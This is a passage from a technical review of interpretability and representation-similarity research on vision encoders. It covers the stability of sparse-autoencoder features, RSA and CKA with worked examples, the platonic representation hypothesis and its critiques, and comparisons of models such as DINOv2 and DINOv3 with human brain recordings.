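*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) partially defends SAEs, based on 96 of them trained on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and the unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces. For example, one run might find the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. These pairs span the same plane even though they have no direction in common. If DINOv2's features behave in the same way, it would be safer to interpret the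 subspace than its individual directions.

The type of SAE also changes how interpretable an encoder appears. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised model. They scored each feature by having a language model propose a meaning for it from captions of image patches, then predict its strength in other patches. For DINOv2 on a subset of ImageNet, the average correlation between predicted and true strength was 0.28 for an SAE with the standard penalty, 0.08 for a TopK SAE and 0.43 for one that picks features one at a time. All three reconstructed the tokens well, with an R² of at least 0.92.

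Sparsity may account for part of the difference, since the share of features active at once ranged from 50% with the standard penalty to 0.8% in the third type. The experiment can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of the SAE's design. On another measure, how closely the images that activate a feature resemble one another, the standard SAE scored highest and the third type lowest. Anyone claiming that DINOv2's features are interpretable therefore needs to specify both the dictionary and the measure.

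### Features from random weights

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors of 100 numbers by combining 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Fel and colleagues' SAE for DINOv2 could therefore have many wrong or missing features, even though they report that it explains 88% of the variance.

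Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. The best of these scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the best version could still adjust its directions, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. When the directions were fixed, the SAEs explained at most 43% of the variance in one comparison, against 81% after full training.

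A random language model can produce features that look interpretable too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores do not separate random models from trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues see such results as a reason to use random models as controls.

For image models, the closest evidence is Li's control, in which the second SAE had fixed random directions. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Random directions therefore would not produce the agreement found between trained SAEs, but DINOv2 itself was fully trained in every case. The missing experiment is to train SAEs on an untrained DINOv2, like the random-initialisation baseline used for probes, and then run Colin and colleagues' participant study and Li's removal test on their features.

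## Comparing image models with the visual cortex and with one another

A feature that reappears in every dictionary trained on an encoder could still be peculiar to that encoder. Many researchers therefore look for agreement between separately trained encoders, or between an encoder and a brain, and treat it as a sign that both have picked up real structure in the world. To measure agreement, they have to compare representations that differ in size and whose individual numbers don't correspond. One encoder may output 768 numbers and another 4,096, while a brain scan has thousands of measurement points.

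### Similarity without matching features

The usual solution is to show both systems the same images and compare how each system arranges them. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two systems' vectors for image $i$. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, calculates the distance between every pair of images in each space and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\left(D^X_{ij},\; D^Y_{ij}\right)$$

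Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, uses dot products instead. In its linear form, after subtracting each space's average vector, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2\;\sum_{i,j}(y_i\cdot y_j)^2}}$$

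and lies between 0 and 1. Neither score changes if someone rotates one of the spaces or multiplies all its vectors by a constant.

Two encoders, X and Y, process four photographs: a beagle indoors, a beagle outdoors, a whippet indoors and a whippet outdoors. Encoder X is the two-number encoder from earlier, with ±5 for the setting and ±1 for the breed. Encoder Y outputs three numbers. The first two are (3, 4) for a beagle and (−3, −4) for a whippet, and the third is 1 outdoors and −1 indoors. Both encoders represent breed and setting, but X's outputs vary more with setting, while Y's vary more with breed.

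| Pair of photographs | Distance in X | Distance in Y | Dot product in X | Dot product in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photograph | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Same breed, different setting | 10 | 2 | −24 | 24 |
| Different breed, same setting | 2 | 10 | 24 | −24 |
| Both different | 10.2 | 10.2 | −26 | −26 |

There are two pairs of each of the last three kinds, and the correlation between the distances in X and those in Y is −0.46. For CKA, each row of the table occurs four times in the sums, which gives 800/10,016, or 0.08. By either measure the encoders are very different. Yet a linear regression can predict Y from X and X from Y perfectly, because it only has to stretch one direction and shrink the other.

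Whether X and Y count as similar therefore depends on whether scale matters. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it does, because they found that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and distances depend mainly on those components. A measure that ignores scale can't distinguish two networks that match in their main directions from two that match only in minor ones.

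Researchers who study the brain often fit a ridge regression that predicts the brain's responses from an image model's features, then test the predictions on new images. The new images are essential because a regression with at least as many independent features as training images can fit any responses to those images. Kornblith and colleagues prove the related result that if a similarity measure is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation of the features, it gives the same score to all encoders with at least as many independent features as images.

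### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument from agreement comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and even types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and the models recover the reality that produces them.

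Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two models by the share of each image's $k$ nearest neighbours that the models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. When language models were given captions of the images, those that were better at predicting text also agreed more with the vision models. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this: fewer representations can solve many tasks than a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

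They also give a proof for an idealised world, in which a contrastive encoder learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. The dot product of two feature vectors then reflects how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict, as in the identifiability theorems for contrastive learning. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption, these frequencies are the same for captions as for images, so an image encoder and a text encoder would give every pair of events the same dot product, up to a constant.

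However, things that often appear together in the training data may not often appear together in the world. If people mostly photograph beagles on sofas, two encoders could learn exactly the same association between beagles and sofas, even if beagles spend most of their time elsewhere.

Agreement between models is evidence of structure in the world only if its other likely causes are absent. One such cause is shared training data. Two pathology encoders trained on slides with hospital signatures would agree closely if both learned to group tissue by hospital. Even separate image collections may not be independent, since DINOv2's features helped to select the images for DINOv3. A shared objective can also cause agreement, because two losses that favour groups of equal size can produce the same groups. Finally, the similarity measure may give high scores to unrelated spaces.

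Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push models towards similar designs, and that an image and a caption don't contain the same information. The agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that networks trained on different datasets learned similar early layers but not similar later ones, though one would expect a shared model of reality to be in the later layers.

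*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that convergence on similar internal structures doesn't establish what those structures represent. For example, the pathology encoders would agree just as closely whether an observer called their shared direction "hospital" or "disease".

### Scores that rise with dimension and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. For two sets of vectors that each contain $d$ independent random numbers, the expected CKA on $n$ images is about $d/(n+d)$. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images to compare vision with language, which gives an expected CKA of 0.43 for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. Real features vary mostly along a few directions, so the CKA expected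 by chance is lower, but it still rises with dimension. The overlap expected by chance between two sets of $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the dimension, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

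To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images in one model, so that its vector for a beagle lines up with the other model's vector for a truck, and recalculate the score many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.50 with a $\tau$ of 0.45 becomes 0.09. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the correction also uses the best score among the shuffled pairs.

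Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that models converge on which images are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

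Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in any detail. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and a photograph of a car may have another vehicle as its neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. When they searched larger collections with the same queries, the overlap between DINOv2's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but more than 99% of the neighbours differed. Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours, $k$, grew with the collection to remain the closest 1%. Images and text therefore seem to share broad categories but not the arrangement within them.

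Agreement between two vision models, by contrast, held steady as the collection grew. This is encouraging for comparisons of image encoders, but those are also the models most likely to share training data and objectives. The comparison with language is a more independent test, and there only coarse agreement remained.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the measures Gröger and colleagues compare differ in what they measure as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) identifies four studies that use different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models.

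### Scores that depend on a few large components

CKA squares the dot products, so a direction with a lot of variance has a disproportionate effect. Suppose two encoders both use ±5 for indoors and outdoors, and each also has ten features of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. Setting accounts for 25/35 of the variance, or 71%, but with many photographs CKA is

$$\frac{25^2}{25^2+10\times 1^2} = 0.98$$

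The two encoders nevertheless have almost nothing in common except that both group images by setting. With 1,000 photographs, half of them outdoors, an image's ten nearest neighbours in each encoder would all share its setting, but the two sets of neighbours would otherwise be unrelated, and their overlap would be about 0.02.

One argument for giving large components extra weight is that they are the ones different training runs reproduce. That is reasonable for studying what dominates a feature space, but it doesn't help show what a model can do. Encoders X and Y have a CKA of only 0.08, although a linear probe can read both breed and setting perfectly from either. In experiments on finger joints, Shkolnikov found the same mismatch in real encoders.

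### Human judgments of similarity

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models with people's judgments of 1,854 objects. The judgments came from 4.7 million trials in which someone saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers fitted a vector to each object so that the vectors predicted these choices, then used them to calculate how similar people find any two objects.

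Supervised and contrastive models matched people about equally well on RSA, with correlations of around 0.4. CLIP models reached about 0.5, and the one purely self-supervised MAE model reached about 0.1. But a model could reach a moderate correlation by separating animals from vehicles, without agreeing with people on finer distinctions.

Takahashi and colleagues therefore used a method that doesn't know which object is which. Given the human distances $D$ and the model distances $D'$, it looks for a matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

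$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the method pairs human object $i$ with model object $k$. The researchers then count how often it has paired an object with itself. The count is necessary because a perfect fit can be wrong. For encoders X and Y, pairing X's outdoor beagle with Y's indoor whippet, and the other way round, makes all the distances agree exactly.

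Several CLIP models matched around 20% of the objects, and some supervised models matched about 10%. No self-supervised model did better than chance. SimCLR and the supervised networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the photographs can't explain the difference between them. After further training with labels, SimCLR models matched about 10%. Takahashi and colleagues attribute fine-grained agreement to linguistic information. When choosing the odd one out, people may also have used knowledge of the objects' names and functions that pictures alone might not supply.

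The contrastive models formed coarse categories similar to people's. In the best matching found for each model, about 25% of objects were placed in the right category, such as food or furniture, compared with about 15% by chance. When the researchers clustered the feature vectors directly, the contrastive models' clusters agreed with the human categories about as well as those of supervised models. MAE stayed at chance in the matching test and scored low in the clustering. This result fits MAE's reconstruction objective, but it comes from a single model and from that model's final layer, which is specialised for reconstruction.

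Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, reached a similar conclusion about SimCLR by studying its mistakes. They gave it ten examples of each new category and recorded which categories it confused. They report that the confusions resembled both how people group the categories and the errors people make when they classify pictures quickly.

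### Retraining DINOv3 to see what makes it brain-like

Most comparisons with the brain use models that differ in several ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch, varying the model size, the length of training and the type of image. They used regression to predict the brain activity of people looking at photographs. Eight people had functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Another four had magnetoencephalography, which locates activity less precisely but can follow it from moment to moment.

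The correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses averaged 0.03 across voxels before training and 0.09 after training the largest model. The best voxel reached 0.45 after training. The model reached half of its final score after about 2% of training.

Model size had a smaller effect. Scores rose from 0.096 for the small model to 0.107 for the giant one. Part of this increase may have nothing to do with learning, because larger vision transformers usually have longer vectors, and even random extra features can help a regression. But the gain was largest in higher regions, and a general benefit from longer vectors wouldn't obviously explain that.

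Three versions, each trained on 10 million images, best test the role of shared data. One was trained on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, so part of the match must come from properties common to very different images, such as edges and textures. The model trained on everyday photographs matched best in every region the researchers highlight, which they suggest is because brains also learn from such scenes. But the participants were looking at everyday photographs, so the other two models also had to process a kind of image they hadn't been trained on. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also can't show whether the match depends on the training objective, because every model was a DINOv3.

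The later a brain response occurred, the later the DINOv3 layer that best predicted it. Raugel and colleagues give the correlation as 0.96 in the text and 0.84 in a caption. During training, the model came to match early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex last. Regions that took longer to match also tended to grow more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). That comparison covers at most 15 regions, and many properties of the cortex change gradually from back to front, so the result needs to be tested against a spatial null model before it is interpreted as a parallel with child development.

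### Other people's brains as the standard

A correlation of 0.09 or 0.45 is hard to judge without knowing how well one person's brain responses predict another's. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used RSA to compare eight people with one another and with 37 vision and language models. Across regions of the cortex, the vision models' average match with the brain closely followed the match between people, with an R² of 0.94. The researchers take this to mean that the models capture much of what people's responses share. But the match between people was also higher where the fMRI signal was more reliable, so differences between regions in how well the models match the brain partly reflect signal quality.

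Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, show that a good score for one brain region can establish little. They compared 47 models with fMRI from ten people watching three-second videos. Very different models were about equally brain-like, including CLIP and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels. With regression, the best models predicted people's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. This comparison favors the models, because another person's scan is noisy and a model's features aren't. With RSA, models matched another person's brain less widely.

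Höfling and colleagues then required a model to match a brain region's pattern of similarities across several regions, as well as the region itself. For example, the primary visual cortex (V1) of one person might have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with V1, a middle region and a high region in other people. If a model's similarities with those regions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, its pattern has a correlation of 1 with the brain's. A second model with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 matches V1 equally well, but its pattern has a correlation of only 0.5 with the brain's. The second model may contain features that help predict every region without resembling V1 in particular.

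These patterns were very consistent between people. Every model fell short of that consistency, and models with equal scores for one region often had quite different patterns. V-JEPA 2, which had the highest overall scores, did poorly on this test for most regions. The researchers conclude that such models can predict brain activity well without working the way the brain does. People watching a video move their eyes and shift their attention in similar ways, which could partly explain why brains share patterns that the models lack.

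If brains agree with one another much better than models agree with brains, a method should be able to align two people's responses without being told which images match. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, did this with fMRI from eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. They trained a separate encoder for each person on brain responses alone, using a contrastive loss that pulled together the responses to repeated viewings of the same photograph. No photograph appeared in more than one person's training data.

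To align two people's spaces, the method runs k-means in each space and matches the cluster centres by how similar each is to the other centres in its own space. These matches give a first rotation from one space to the other, which the method improves by repeatedly pairing nearest neighbours. Because rotations preserve all distances, the method can't stretch the spaces to make them fit. It then combines the rotations between pairs of people into one rotation per person.

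The test used 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were not used in training. When one person's response to a photograph was compared with all of another person's responses, the response to the same photograph ranked 2.1 on average, compared with 258 by chance, and came first 82% of the time. Before the final step, rotations between pairs of people gave an average rank of 2.7. Supervised regression, which was given the matches between training photographs, reached 1.6.

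This is strong evidence that people's visual responses share an arrangement, and neither shared photographs nor a flexible mapping can explain the result. However, all eight encoders had the same architecture and loss, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say they haven't separated the effect of these choices from that of the brains. Good retrieval also doesn't require equal distances. The RSA correlation between two people averaged 0.63, so the geometry was similar but far from identical. Agreement between members of one species, with similar eyes and experience, is also weaker evidence about the world than agreement between very different systems would be.

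Artificial models matched these brain spaces less well, even with supervision. When the mapping from DINOv2's final layer preserved distances as far as the difference in dimensions allowed, the correct photograph ranked 22.7 on average. With ridge regression, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, the average rank improved to 5.9. Like encoders X and Y, DINOv2 and the visual cortex apparently differ partly in how much weight they give to information that both contain.
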